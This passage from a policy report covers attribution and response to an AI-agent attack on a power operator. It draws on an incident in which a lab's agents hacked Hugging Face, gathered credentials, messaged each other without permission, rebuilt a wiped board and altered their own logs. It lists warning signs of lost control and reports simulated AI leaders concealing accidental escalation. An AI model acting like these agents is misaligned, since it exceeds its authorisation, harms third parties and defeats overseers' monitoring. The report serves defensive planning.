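Multiplying each explanation's probability by the likelihood of an attack this fast gives 0.18 for a state, 0.07 for criminals and 0.045 for a lab's agents. Dividing each by their total, 0.295, produces the third row. The probability of a lab accident has tripled, but a state is still the most likely explanation. Its probability has even risen slightly, because the attack's speed counted more heavily against criminals. An official who stopped there would have reasoned correctly but reached the wrong conclusion about Hugging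 Face.

The choice of target then reverses the ranking, because the answers to a benchmark (an AI test) would greatly help an AI agent trying to pass it but are almost useless to a spy or a thief.

The real evidence was more mixed. According to the Hugging Face timeline that Schneier quotes, the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets apparently connected with such tests. But OpenAI's technical report adds that they obtained credentials and some internal data and downloaded four private code repositories, which a spy might well want. Suppose the probability of seeing this mix is 0.2 if a state was responsible, 0.1 if criminals were, and 0.8 if a lab's agents were. A state attack and a lab accident are then equally probable, at about 0.46 each.

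From that tie, different kinds of further evidence would have very different effects:

- Intelligence agencies look for a foreign plan and find nothing. If they would miss a real plan half the time, the probability of a lab accident rises only to about 0.59.
- A developer finds the victim's stolen credentials in its own agents' files. If that is 90% likely after a lab accident and 1% likely otherwise, the probability rises to about 0.99.

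An intercepted order from a foreign government could be decisive evidence of an attack. But when no government is involved, intelligence agencies can report only that they found no evidence of one, while a developer can find positive evidence by matching the incident to its own records. Developer records can therefore matter more than intelligence collection in an AI emergency.

The starting probability of 0.05 is debatable. Sabin reports that Anthropic and Meta have also said their models hacked real systems during testing, which would justify a higher figure now. With the figures in the table, even a starting probability of 0.01 would end at about 0.62. A more serious weakness is that the calculation leaves out hijacking and ordinary operator error. If a foreign state had hijacked the lab's agents, the developer would find the same stolen credentials, so investigators would still need to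 check who had been giving the agents instructions. Multiplying the likelihoods also assumes that the pieces of evidence are independent under each explanation, but in practice they may overlap.

Developers' records also have limits. A developer may not check them, as the RubyGems case suggests, or may not want to share what it finds. Covino and colleagues think the AI laws of California, Illinois and New York would be unlikely to compel answers about an incident of this size. Officials would also need lawful access to private logs. If the power operator's attackers were running an open-weight model on their own machines, the developer might have no logs for officials to request, and intelligence and payment records would matter more.

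### Warning signs of a loss of control

OpenAI had several warnings before July 19. In late May, an internal team noticed agents exchanging messages and using the internet without permission. A monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27, and on-call staff advised that the test could continue. On July 5, responders found that someone or something had gained administrator access to an internal system, and they took it offline. OpenAI explains in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the leaders handling the July 5 incident did not grasp the extent of the agents' communication. The company now plans written triggers for escalating such behaviour.

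The incident suggests several signs that operators are losing control of their agents:

- Agents reach networks or systems that their operators have closed to them.
- They collect credentials or administrator powers that their task does not require.
- Agents that should work separately share discoveries and divide up work.
- The behaviour returns after staff have removed its cause. OpenAI wiped the agents' message board in early July, and they had built another by July 8.
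- Agents alter the records of their own actions.
- They continue when their task no longer gives them a good reason to. Some had found the correct answer days before they stopped attacking Hugging Face.

Any one of these signs on its own may have an innocent explanation. For instance, OpenAI trains some agents to work together, so communication between agents is not necessarily alarming. Several signs appearing together, or any sign returning after a fix, deserve a much faster response. The power operator could see some signs on its own network, such as agents coming back after its staff had removed them. Others, including unauthorised messages between agents, might be visible only to whoever was running the agents.

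These signs do not identify the cause. A foreign service could deliberately launch agents and then lose control of them. The power operator would then face a state attack and a loss of control at the same time.

### First steps that suit every explanation

Investigators need not settle the cause before acting. Hugging Face contained its intruder, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced credentials without knowing whose agents they were. The equivalent steps in the power case would be sensible whether the agents belonged to a spy agency, a gang or a careless laboratory:

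- Disconnect the affected control equipment from the agents and restore power by other means, including manual operation where possible.
- Copy the logs and preserve the rented servers' memory and storage before wiping anything. OpenAI kept the storage of the system it took offline on July 5.
- Cancel exposed credentials and keep a list of them. Such a match let OpenAI and Hugging Face connect their investigations.
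- Inform the FBI and CISA, and warn other utilities about the weakness the agents used.
- Send major AI developers and cloud companies a description of the activity and ask them to check their own systems immediately. This costs little if a state turns out to be responsible and could save days if a developer is.

Covino and colleagues propose three ways to speed up that last request: a common format for alerts about AI agents, a permanent exchange among model and cloud companies, and verifiable identifiers for agents that interact with critical infrastructure. An identifier would help most with a legitimate agent that had gone wrong, because a hostile operator would probably remove or forge it.

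Responders also need tools that work on real attack data. Hugging Face first tried commercial AI models, but the models' safeguards blocked much of the material because they could not tell a defender from an attacker. The company switched to an open-weight model on its own computers, which also kept the stolen credentials in-house. A power company would do better to choose and test such a model before an emergency.

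Leaders can wait for better attribution before acting against a particular culprit, especially with sanctions or retaliation abroad. Public statements should keep to what investigators know. On July 16, Hugging Face told its users that an AI system had attacked the company and that the company did not know which model was involved. Schneier thinks there would have been an international crisis if the model had come from a Chinese company.

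## How a wrong attribution could turn an accident into an international conflict

Suppose investigators in the power case find that the agents run on an open-weight model from a Chinese company. This is weak evidence that China was responsible, since anyone can run such a model. *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* (Sherman, 2026) points out that the model Hugging Face used for its own investigation in July was also Chinese, Z.ai's GLM 5.2. But an official who has to explain a blackout might blame China without waiting for stronger evidence.

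### From accusation to counter-attack

The trouble would probably start with a public accusation, such as a cabinet member telling reporters that China has attacked the grid. Retracting it would be embarrassing, so officials would have a reason to interpret new evidence as supporting the accusation.

The Pentagon then raises its alert level in the Pacific, a sensible precaution if the accusation is right. Chinese commanders see ships leaving port and cannot easily tell whether this is a precaution or preparation for a strike. They raise their own alert level, and some American analysts take that as a further sign of a Chinese plan.

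Next, the president approves a cyber operation against the Chinese networks that supposedly control the agents. The blackout continues because China never controlled the agents. China's leaders know they ordered no attack, so they see the American operation as unprovoked and the accusation as a pretext. They respond by disrupting an American port. Officials in Washington, who already blame China for the blackout, see this as a second Chinese attack.

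The evidence for the original accusation has not improved at any point. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) suggests that AI could speed up such an escalation, turning a minor crisis into a major war without the intermediate steps at which governments usually have a chance to stop. This is a forecast, but a case from 1998 shows how the early steps can look to the people involved.

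### Solar Sunrise

In February 1998 the United States was close to war with Iraq over access for weapons inspectors and was sending about 2,000 Marines and a third aircraft carrier to the Persian Gulf. On February 3 an Air Force team told the FBI that someone was breaking into military computers. By late February the intruders had compromised at least 11 Defense Department systems, according to records collected by the National Security Archive (2023), a research group that publishes declassified documents. Investigators called the case Solar Sunrise.

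Three clues pointed to Iraq. The intrusions began as the troops prepared to leave, and they reached logistics systems that the military needed to move those troops. Some of the traffic passed through Emirnet, an internet provider in the United Arab Emirates and one of the few gateways into Iraq. John Hamre, the deputy defence secretary, told President Clinton early on that these might be the first shots of a cyber war, perhaps by Iraq, according to The Irish Times' *Cyber attack reveals need for more security*. Hamre later said in CBS News' *A Hack In The Military's Armor* that the Pentagon did not know the attack's origin when he briefed the president.

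The intruders turned out to be two 16-year-olds in California, with help from a teenager in Israel. *Items proposed for dissemination to the NSC*, a memo by FBI director Freeh (1998), describes how investigators found them. The investigators obtained a court order to intercept data, used the results to get search warrants, and searched both Californian boys' homes on February 25. The boys confessed in front of their parents. In March, American investigators flew to Israel to seek help with the evidence there.

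The clues were all true, but they fitted teenage hackers about as well as they fitted Iraq. Hackers often route their traffic through other countries, and teenagers like military targets. The method also made a sophisticated enemy less likely, since people had been exploiting the same flaw for about a year, according to Freeh's memo.

The records suggest this episode was less dangerous than a near miss. Officials suspected Iraq, told the president and then let the investigation run for three weeks. The Pentagon set up a crisis team and put staff on 24-hour shifts to monitor and clean its systems, as Hamre recalls in DVIDS's *Hamre Acts to Hamper Hackers*. Those steps made sense whoever was responsible. The FBI's new infrastructure protection centre coordinated the agencies, and its first director, Michael Vatis, credits that arrangement with the quick result. He has an interest in saying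 so, but a criminal investigation did correct the military's first suspicion. The pressure to act was also much lower than it would be in the power case, because the intruders reached only unclassified systems and nobody lost electricity.

### What international law allows

Under the International Law Commission's *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), which lawyers generally accept as a statement of customary law, a state is responsible for the acts of its own organs, such as an army or intelligence service, and of private people who act on its instructions or under its direction or control. It is not automatically responsible for everything else that comes from its territory. If a Chinese company's agents escaped from a test and reached the power operator, the company's nationality alone would not make the harm China's act. The harm probably would be China's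 act if a Chinese intelligence service had launched the agents, even if they had gone beyond their orders. States have almost never applied these rules to AI agents.

A government may still bear some responsibility for harm that private actors launch from its territory. CCDCOE's *Scenario 06*, a legal analysis from a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre in Estonia, treats states as having a duty not to knowingly let others use their territory for wrongful cyber acts. Australia and a growing number of other states agree, but Britain, Canada, Israel and New Zealand have described this as a voluntary norm. The duty covers only what a state knowingly allows, and in the first days of an AI accident the host government may know less than the victim.

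A state may use military force in self-defence only against an armed attack, and the force must be necessary and proportionate. To decide whether a cyber operation qualifies as an armed attack, lawyers usually compare its scale and effects with those of an ordinary military attack. A power cut affecting some customers would probably not qualify, but one that killed many hospital patients might. The state using force also has to prove its case. In 2003 the International Court of Justice rejected the American claim of self-defence for strikes on Iranian oil platforms in the 1980s, partly because the United States had not proved that Iran was responsible for the attacks on shipping.

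Below that level, a state can take countermeasures. These are acts that would normally be illegal, such as disrupting another state's networks, but become lawful when their purpose is to make a wrongdoer stop and repair the harm. Before taking them, the victim normally has to offer to negotiate and call on the other state to stop.

CCDCOE's *Scenario 21* describes a state that retaliates against the wrong country. State A damages State B's power grid and plants evidence that implicates State C. State B's intelligence service wrongly confirms that State C was responsible, and State B then causes a blackout there. State B is legally responsible for that blackout even if its mistake was honest, because countermeasures are lawful only against a state that actually committed the wrong. State C cannot hold State A responsible for what State B did to it.

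International courts tend to require "clear and convincing evidence" before accepting that a state had grounds for countermeasures. But a government that took countermeasures on such evidence would still have broken the law if its attribution turned out to be wrong. A safer option is retorsion, which means unfriendly but lawful acts such as expelling diplomats. A mistaken expulsion can damage relations, but it is lawful even without proof of wrongdoing.

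### How sure a government should be before it retaliates

The same trade-off can be put in numbers. Let *p* be the probability that the suspected state really did attack. Retaliating against an innocent state costs *W*, and failing to answer a real attack costs *L*. The expected cost of retaliating is then (1 − *p*) × *W*, and the expected cost of holding back is *p* × *L*. Retaliation is the cheaper choice only when

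*p* > *W* / (*W* + *L*)

If wrongful retaliation would be nine times as bad as failing to respond, so that *W* = 9 and *L* = 1, the threshold is 0.9. In the earlier example, a state was the most likely explanation after the first piece of evidence, but its probability of 0.61 would be far too low to justify retaliation.

The threshold applies to the probability that one particular state attacked. Officials might be 95% sure that some government was responsible, but if they gave China 60% and Russia 35%, neither would reach the threshold. Each kind of response also has its own threshold. Expelling diplomats by mistake might do only as much harm as letting an attack go unanswered, which gives a threshold of 0.5. For a missile strike with *W* = 99, the threshold is 0.99.

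Continuing damage lowers the threshold because it raises *L*, the harm from not answering a real attack. If *L* grows to 3, the threshold falls to 9/12, or 0.75. If *L* reaches 9, the threshold falls to 0.5. But the extra damage counts toward *L* only if retaliation would prevent it. If the power operator can cut the agents off and restore supply by hand, officials have much less reason to strike quickly.

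Waiting for evidence has the opposite effect. Suppose *p* is 0.8, *W* is 9 and *L* is 3. Waiting two days would add 1 to the harm if the attack is real, but would bring evidence that points to the correct conclusion 90% of the time.

| Choice | Cost if the state attacked | Cost if it did not | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retaliate now | 0 | 9 | 1.80 |
| Never retaliate | 3 | 0 | 2.40 |
| Wait two days, then follow the evidence | 1.3 | 0.9 | 1.22 |

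The figures in the last row include a 10% chance that the evidence misleads officials into either leaving a real attack unanswered or punishing an innocent state. Because *p* is above the threshold of 0.75, the simple rule favours retaliating at once over never retaliating. But the expected loss from waiting is about a third lower than from retaliating at once, and waiting would remain the best choice unless the delay itself added more than about 1.7 to that loss. Waiting has this advantage only if new evidence could change the decision.

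These figures are illustrative, and nobody can measure *W* when it includes a small chance of nuclear war. An official who wanted to strike could choose numbers that justify a strike. The rule is probably most useful for making advisers say how sure they are and how much harm they think a mistake would do.

### War games and experiments

RAND ran four exercises in 2025 that come close to the power case, with 11 to 14 players in each (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, *Infinite Potential*, 2025). The players, who included former senior officials, acted as the president's main national security advisers. In the first round, a cyberattack of unknown origin had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. In the second, set a week later, the players learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had carried it out.

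If the players blamed China, they saw an act of war and wanted to move forces to pre-empt China around Taiwan, but if they blamed a rogue AI, they wanted China's help in locking down networks. They thought doing both would be very hard. Misattribution is therefore more dangerous in an AI emergency than in an ordinary hack, because the wrong response could drive away a country whose help the United States needs.

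Players who feared further attacks leaned towards more aggressive action, despite the uncertainty. They also looked for steps that would be right in every case, such as strengthening infrastructure defences and isolating data centres that might be compromised. The exercises give an idea of how experienced people reason, but they cannot show how much uncertainty changed the players' decisions, because RAND did not give comparison groups different attributions.

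Players showed more restraint in exercises described by The Republic of Agora (2025), which involved Chinese and Russian attacks. In every session, they tried to retaliate enough to deter the attacker without starting a full-scale war. They held back because they were unsure of the attribution, and they struggled to say what a proportionate response would be. One complained that nobody would know about a covert or cyber response, while the American public would want something visible. This is worrying because the responses that reassure voters may be the ones with the highest *W*.

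In survey experiments reported in *Escalation Firebreaks in the Cyber, Conventional, and Nuclear Domains*, Kreps and Schneider (2019) gave Americans scenarios in which different kinds of attack had comparable effects. Respondents were less willing to support military retaliation when the attack was a cyberattack. Public opinion may therefore give a president more time than the player in the exercise assumed, though survey respondents are not living through a blackout.

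AI advisers could be less restrained than people. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) had AI models play the leaders of rival states in 21 simulated nuclear crises. Accidental escalation occurred in 18 of the games. The models were privately told of their own accidents and prompted to consider telling the other side, but none explicitly said the escalation was unintended. Their opponents tended to interpret accidents as aggression. People make the same mistake in real crises, so a government that asked an AI model to interpret an adversary's behaviour might get an answer that repeats its own bias.

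The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) describes a simulation held in Washington in April 2025. It began with ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at a leading AI laboratory. Signs of foreign interference then appeared, along with weaknesses in infrastructure and a report that China might have achieved artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches people at every intellectual task). Participants played American agencies, including the CIA and State Department, and foreign governments, including China's.

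The teams struggled to verify the intelligence and agree on a proportionate response. One participant, Peter Huang, said afterwards that there was "no plan, no manual", and doubted that anyone could write a comprehensive one. The institute published no figures on how often teams chose to escalate, so the simulation is better evidence that teams were confused than that they were aggressive. It does suggest that officials could easily link an accident to an international rivalry. If they heard about a laboratory failure and a Chinese breakthrough on the same afternoon, they would be tempted to connect the two, even if the events were unrelated.

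### Hotlines and shared evidence

China and the United States agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for AI incidents and sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying in November that the wider dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems".

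EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that public statements did not explain who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. Staffing matters because the Treasury has been the public face of the talks, while the armed forces will have their own line of communication. In the power case, one American official could tell China that the event was probably an accident while another called it an attack. Whoever leads the response at home would need to control both messages.

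The two governments also need to agree on which incidents warrant a call. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) tested a set of triggers on ten incidents to decide whether to escalate each incident, issue an alert or discard it. The Chinese espionage campaign that used Claude met the bar for escalation, while an AI coding agent's public attack on a software maintainer for rejecting its work merited only an alert.

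A hotline message is most useful if the other side can check it. A plain denial barely changes *p*, because a guilty government would issue one too. American investigators could ask China for the same check of company records that they would request from AI developers at home, and send a list of server addresses, times and stolen credentials to compare. The message would also have a legal effect in states that accept the duty over their territory, because a government that had received it could no longer say it did not know. A guilty state could use the list to destroy evidence. Investigators could reduce this risk by preserving their own copies first and holding back a few details to test any explanation they received.

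Lim and Kok (2026) suggest in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that mistrust may be a bigger obstacle than technology. China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart in February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. In October, Senator Maria Cantwell proposed a secure line with China, modelled on the Cold War link between Washington and Moscow, that would explicitly cover a loss of control over an autonomous system (IANS, *US senator proposes AI crisis hotline with China*, 2026). Agreeing on that category in advance would make it easier for a government to admit to an accident.

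Presidents Trump and Xi also agreed in November that no major military operation should start without human involvement, according to Bessent in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This could prevent an automated counter-attack, but people can misattribute an incident on their own, as Solar Sunrise showed.

### Attackers who pretend to be an accident

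If a hostile government knows that the United States will not retaliate below 90% certainty, it can make its attack look like a laboratory accident and keep the probability that it was responsible at 70%. Each unanswered attack may encourage another. This is a good reason to include lost deterrence in *L*. Doing so lowers the threshold for retaliation.

Deterrence depends more on whether the attacker is eventually punished than on how soon. Suppose an attacker would gain 1 unit from an attack and lose 4 from the eventual punishment. The attack stops being worthwhile once the chance of punishment exceeds 25%, even if investigators need months to make their case. Punishing an innocent state also weakens deterrence, because a state that expects retaliation whatever it does gains less from restraint.

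Disguising an attack as an accident also has drawbacks for the attacker. A developer whose agents caused a real accident can normally produce logs, stop the agents and help the victim repair the damage. The United States could ask for all three from any government whose territory or companies appeared to be involved, without accusing it of anything. An attacker would have to abandon the operation and forge convincing records, or refuse and look more suspicious. A refusal would not prove guilt, since an innocent government might also want to protect its secrets. But a second or third "accident" from the same country would be much harder to believe.

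The case for a fast response is strongest when a cyberattack may be the opening move of an invasion, because even a few hours' delay could be very damaging. But officials would then have other evidence, such as troop movements, and could prepare their own forces to defend without striking anyone. The hardest case would be if AI made reliable attribution impossible, which *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* warns could happen. Waiting would then bring no useful evidence, and governments would have to rely mainly on systems that are hard to disrupt.

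## How the US military supports civilian agencies in a cyber or AI emergency

While officials tried to work out who was behind the agents, the power operator would still need help clearing them from its network. CISA leads that work, but if it ran short of specialists, it could ask the Pentagon for some through a procedure called Defense Support of Civil Authorities (DSCA). The main rules for DSCA are in Directive 3025.18, issued in 2010, which keeps federal troops under military command on such missions. In August 2026, the Department of War's official list of its rules, *DoW Issuances*, still included the directive, as last amended in March 2018.

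### From request to withdrawal

Requests for military help normally start at the local level. According to the Congressional Research Service, the national plan for disasters calls for local and state governments to use their own resources first and ask for federal help only when those are overwhelmed. The lead federal agency then asks the Pentagon for whatever civilian agencies lack. This agency is very often the Department of Homeland Security, according to the Center for Law and Military Operations' *Domestic Operational Law Handbook* (2021), a guide for military lawyers. The Congressional Research Service (2020) adds that a defense coordinating officer, the Pentagon's contact at the scene, sometimes checks the request first.

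The Department of Defense's directive requires a request for military support to be in writing and to include a promise to repay the department. In an urgent case, an official can ask for immediate help by phone and send the paperwork later. The president or the secretary of defense can also authorise support without a request.

The civilian assistant secretary of defense responsible for homeland defence can approve most requests. That official consults the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the commands involved, and must tell the secretary of defense immediately. The secretary personally decides on most help to law enforcement, on chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, and on anything that might involve lethal force. Military help with riots normally needs the president's authorisation as well. The directive sets no deadline for any of these decisions.

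Once a request for military help is approved, the Joint Staff finds the forces. A command such as Northern Command then runs the operation, following the civilian lead agency's priorities.

Approved support has no standard end date. The Center for Law and Military Operations noted in May 2021 that the military's help with the Covid-19 pandemic had lasted more than a year. The end of an AI emergency could be particularly hard to recognise, because AI agents may return after staff think they have removed them. It would be sensible for CISA to state in its request what has to happen before the specialists leave, such as two weeks without any sign of the agents.

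### The six tests

The Pentagon assesses every request against six tests.

| Test | What officials consider | How it might apply to the power operator |
|---|---|---|
| Legality | Whether the help complies with the law | Repairing the operator's network is easier to justify than searching the rented servers |
| Lethality | Whether troops might use lethal force or face it | Very unlikely for network specialists |
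| Risk | Whether the troops would be safe | Low, except near damaged electrical equipment |
| Cost | Who pays, and the effect on the Pentagon's budget | Depends on which agency asks |
| Appropriateness | Whether helping is in the Pentagon's interest | A stronger case if the blackout reaches military bases |
| Readiness | Whether the military can still do its other main jobs | Probably the hardest test, because few people have the skills |

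The directive doesn't weight the six tests, so an official could approve a request that does badly on one. None of them requires the Pentagon to know who launched the agents, so it could approve help on the first day. But suspicion could still affect the readiness test, because commanders who thought a foreign state was responsible would want to keep their best specialists free for the next attack.

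### Immediate response authority

Immediate response authority lets a military commander, or a civilian official in charge of Pentagon resources, help in an emergency without approval from above when there isn't time to wait for it. A civil authority, such as the mayor of a flooded town, must have asked for the help, and conditions must be "imminently serious". The help must be meant to save lives, prevent suffering or limit great damage to property. The commander or official must report the response up the chain of command at once, but cannot refuse or delay help because the town won't promise to pay.

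This authority has no fixed time limit, but within 72 hours of receiving the request, the official in charge must review whether the military is still needed. If a mayor asks for help at 6 a.m. on Monday and troops arrive on Tuesday, the review is still due by 6 a.m. on Thursday. The help must stop once civilian agencies have enough people and have started work, or when a superior orders it to end.

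Commanders cannot use this authority to make civilians do anything. In the power case, an Army base could lend generators to a local hospital, but its commander could not order the data centre to switch off the rented servers. Under the directive, commanders must also judge how far from their base they can respond, taking transport and supplies into account. That makes sense for generators, but distance matters little when a specialist could log in from another state.

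### Who pays

Most requests rely on one of two statutes for repayment. One is the Stafford Act, the main federal law on disaster relief. Under it, a governor normally has to ask the president to declare an emergency or a major disaster, and must show that the state has activated its response plan and still cannot cope.

The Economy Act lets one federal agency buy goods or services from another without a declaration. According to *Defense Civil Support* (2017), a report by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office, the supplying agency must be able to provide them, and the buyer must be unable to get them more cheaply or conveniently by contract. CISA could use the Act on the first morning of the power emergency, but would have to pay from its own budget. A Stafford Act declaration might take longer, but federal disaster funds could then cover the military's costs.

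The armed services start billing within 30 days of the end of the month in which they did the work, and the final bill is due within 90 days of the end of the event. If the military is helping a law enforcement agency, the assistant secretary can waive up to $500,000, provided the work is part of normal training or operations or benefits the troops about as much as such training would.

### Whether a digital incident can be a disaster

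According to Davis's *Air Force Cyber Law Primer*, the Stafford Act defines a major disaster as a natural catastrophe, or a fire, flood or explosion from any cause. A purely digital incident, such as agents stealing records or disabling an office network, does not fit. The definition of an emergency is much wider and covers any occasion on which the president decides that states need federal help to save lives, protect property or public health and safety, or avert a catastrophe. It does not require physical damage, so a president could probably declare an emergency over a digital incident if the danger was serious enough.

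The power case could qualify as an emergency once the blackout threatened hospitals or water supplies. If the agents overloaded a transformer and it caught fire or exploded, the incident might also count as a major disaster, which allows a wider range of aid.

The governor would also find it awkward to ask for help with the network itself, because the Stafford Act is for emergencies that state and local governments cannot handle, and the one struggling here is a private company. The governor could more easily show that the state had run out of generators and emergency shelters. Officials might therefore use the Stafford Act for the effects of the blackout and the Economy Act for the work on the network.

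Disaster officials and cyber officials could also misunderstand each other because their severity scales run in opposite directions. The *National Cyber Incident Response Plan Annexes* show the two scales side by side, with the worst disaster at level 1 and the worst cyber incident at level 5. If CISA told FEMA that the agents had caused a "level 1" incident, CISA would mean a minor problem, but FEMA staff might prepare for a catastrophe.

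### Separate rules for cyber incidents

In June 2017 the Pentagon issued an interim memorandum with extra rules for what it calls Defense Support to Cyber Incident Response. The memorandum was due to expire after a year, but the Pentagon later extended it. Davis gives June 2021 as the new expiry date, with work under way on a permanent replacement.

Davis's account shows how the Pentagon adapted a procedure built around physical disasters to private computer networks. The six tests still applied, with extra attention to any effect on the military's own networks. Specialists could work on site or remotely, and they could be troops, civilian staff or contractors. But the Pentagon would consider a request only if it included two things in writing:

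- an acknowledgement by the organisation receiving help that federal support might include military support, which would come through the lead federal agency
- permission for the Pentagon to access the relevant information and systems, such as networks, servers and databases.

The second condition is the main limit on military work inside private networks. A power company can let specialists into systems it controls, but not into the rented servers, which belong to the data centre and hold other customers' data. The company might also give them access to its office network but not to the equipment that controls the power supply, and the agents could be in both.

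The 2017 rules also narrowed immediate response authority. A mayor can ask the nearest base for help in a flood, but in a cyber incident the request had to come from the federal agency leading asset response or threat response, normally CISA or the FBI. This probably reduces the risk that specialists from a nearby base will accidentally wipe evidence the FBI needs. But it also means the fastest route to military help depends on CISA or the FBI having someone free to make the request.

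Kenneth Rapuano, then the assistant secretary responsible, wanted to "normalize" cyber support by making it part of ordinary Defense Support of Civil Authorities (DSCA), according to Defense Daily's *DoD Working Normalize Cyber Security Support For Homeland, Rapuano Says*. A single procedure would be easier to learn and practise. But cyber support may involve reading a company's private data, which troops clearing a road rarely need to do, so any combined procedure would still need a rule on permission to access that data.

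The NSA's technical help to civil authorities comes under a separate executive order, so a request to the NSA could follow a different path from a request to Cyber Command.

### Northern Command or Cyber Command

In 2016 the Pentagon had not settled which of its commands would run a cyber support mission. GAO's *Civil Support* (2016) found that Northern Command's plan named Northern Command, while other guidance and the officials the auditors interviewed named Cyber Command. Both had a reasonable claim, since Northern Command regularly works with disaster agencies and Cyber Command has the specialists and the means to direct them.

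The auditors also found no guidance on the role in a cyber incident of a dual-status commander, who links federal troops and the state-commanded National Guard. Northern Command officials described a recent exercise in which some Pentagon and Guard forces were outside that commander's control and did not work together well.

Nobody had yet had to resolve these contradictions in a real emergency. Northern Command officials said no lead federal agency had ever asked for military help with a cyber incident, according to Defense One's *The Pentagon Still Hasn't Decided Who's In Charge If America Comes Under Cyberattack* (2016). Cyber Command's deputy commander, James McLaughlin, was more confident. He said "I think we know how to do it" and described a recent planning meeting with Northern Command, according to Defense One's *DOD says it's prepared to support civilian response to a cyberattack*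 (2016).

When GAO reviewed the subject again in November 2017, officials still disagreed about which command would be in charge, despite that year's memorandum. The Pentagon had also not held an exercise to test how its commands would direct a cyber support mission. Cyber Command cited its Cyber Guard exercise, which GAO says tested the Pentagon's part in responding to a serious attack on American infrastructure in 2015. But officials at the Pentagon and Homeland Security agreed that Cyber Guard mostly tested tactical work.

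The Pentagon was also late in updating its training. Directive 41 had given agencies until December 2016 to do this, and the Pentagon had not done it by August 2017. It also could not give the auditors a list of trained senior officials who could join a coordination group. Pentagon officials replied that troops train for military missions and can apply the same skills when civilians need help. This is a fair point about technical skills, but it is less convincing about legal and administrative work, since defending a military network does not teach troops how to get permission from a power company.

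GAO has since marked its 2016 recommendation as implemented. It credits the 2017 memorandum, a 2019 order that added cyber incidents to the military's standing instructions for civil support, and a draft instruction on dual-status commanders. The memorandum is weak evidence that the problem was solved, because GAO had already found that it left the roles unclear. The 2019 order may have settled which command is in charge, but GAO's public summary does not name one. The Pentagon also began raising Cyber Command to the same rank as Northern Command in 2017, which strengthened Cyber Command's position but did not determine which of the two would lead.

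The Department of Defense's inspector general found in 2021 that Cyber Command had developed a process for Homeland Security to request its help, but the group responsible for carrying out a 2018 memorandum on such cooperation had no implementation plan with milestones and deadlines. In the power case, CISA would therefore have an established way to ask for help, but it should find out early which command would direct the military personnel sent.

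### Where the power operator's request would stall

The first problem is who should request DSCA. The operator cannot, because the directive allows private organisations to do so only for special events, such as major sports competitions. The operator would have to persuade a public body to ask, and several could do so for different reasons.

| Who asks | Likely request | Who could approve it | Who would probably pay |
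|---|---|---|---|
| CISA | Specialists to clear the operator's network | The assistant secretary | CISA, under the Economy Act |
| FBI | Help searching the rented servers | The secretary of defense | The FBI, unless the Pentagon waives the cost |
| FEMA, at the governor's request | Generators and fuel | The assistant secretary | Federal disaster funds, under the Stafford Act |
| Mayor | Generators from a nearby base | The base commander, if there is no time to ask | The town, if it can |

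The FBI's request would be the most sensitive because the Posse Comitatus Act restricts military help with law enforcement. All four requests could arrive on the same afternoon, and CISA and the FBI might want the same specialists. Directive 41's coordination group could set priorities, but only after someone noticed that the requests overlapped.

If CISA asked first, the 2017 rules would require the operator's lawyers to sign the acknowledgement and the permission. They would probably want to know what data the specialists could copy, who else would see it and who would be liable if a mistake made the blackout worse. If the operator refused to sign, the military could not work inside its network on this basis, however serious the blackout. Utilities could save hours by agreeing on the wording with CISA before an emergency. The data centre would need to give its own permission for any work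 on its servers, and its other customers might object.

Next, the Pentagon has to find people. Michael Rogers, then head of Cyber Command and the NSA, told senators in 2016 that the department was not "resourced or tasked" to defend every computer in the country, according to Nextgov's *How should the Pentagon confront civil cyber emergencies?* (2016). CISA may not know whether the military has anyone familiar with the operator's equipment. The directive encourages the Pentagon to tell civil authorities in advance what kinds of help it can offer, but not to list particular units. If the agents spread to other utilities, competition for specialists would increase. The Center for Law and Military Operations warns that supporting civil authorities during a continuing attack may affect the military's ability to defend the country.

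The military specialists who arrive might know networks well but know very little about the model running the agents. The model's developer would be more likely to recognise the agents' behaviour, as OpenAI eventually did after the Hugging Face intrusion, but DSCA gives the Pentagon no power to make a developer help. CISA should therefore contact AI companies at the same time as it asks for military specialists.

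This also complicates the funding, because CISA would not meet the Economy Act's condition for buying the work from the Pentagon if an AI company could do it more cheaply or conveniently under a contract. The 2017 rules allowed the Pentagon to send contractors, so a company's engineers could in principle join a military team. A direct contract with CISA would usually be simpler and would leave a civilian agency in charge of them. But if the agents were using an open-weight model, the developer might be unable to help. CISA would then have a stronger reason to ask for military specialists, who would have to study the agents' behaviour from the operator's records.

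## Limits on US troops enforcing the law at home

Military specialists would enter the power operator's network with the operator's written permission, but the data centre has given no such permission for the rented servers. If the data centre refused to switch them off, a president might consider sending soldiers to do it. The main legal obstacle is the Posse Comitatus Act of 1878, named after the old term for the citizens a sheriff could call on to help enforce the law.

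### What the Act forbids and whom it covers

The Act makes it a crime to "willfully" use any part of the Army, Navy, Marine Corps, Air Force or Space Force to execute the laws, unless the Constitution or Congress has "expressly authorized" it. The penalty is a fine, up to two years in prison, or both. In *Newsom v. Trump*, federal judge Charles Breyer (2025) explains that Congress wanted to stop federal troops from policing polling places in the South. Without those troops, nobody would have enforced the voting rights of newly freed Black men.

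According to the Brennan Center's *The Posse Comitatus Act, Explained*, the Act covers only federal military personnel. The Coast Guard has its own law enforcement powers and is exempt. National Guard members are exempt while they serve under a governor, but not once the president has called them into federal service. The Congressional Research Service's *The Posse Comitatus Act and Related Matters* reports that courts have also applied the Act to civilian employees of the armed forces, so sending civilian technicians instead of soldiers would not necessarily avoid its limits.

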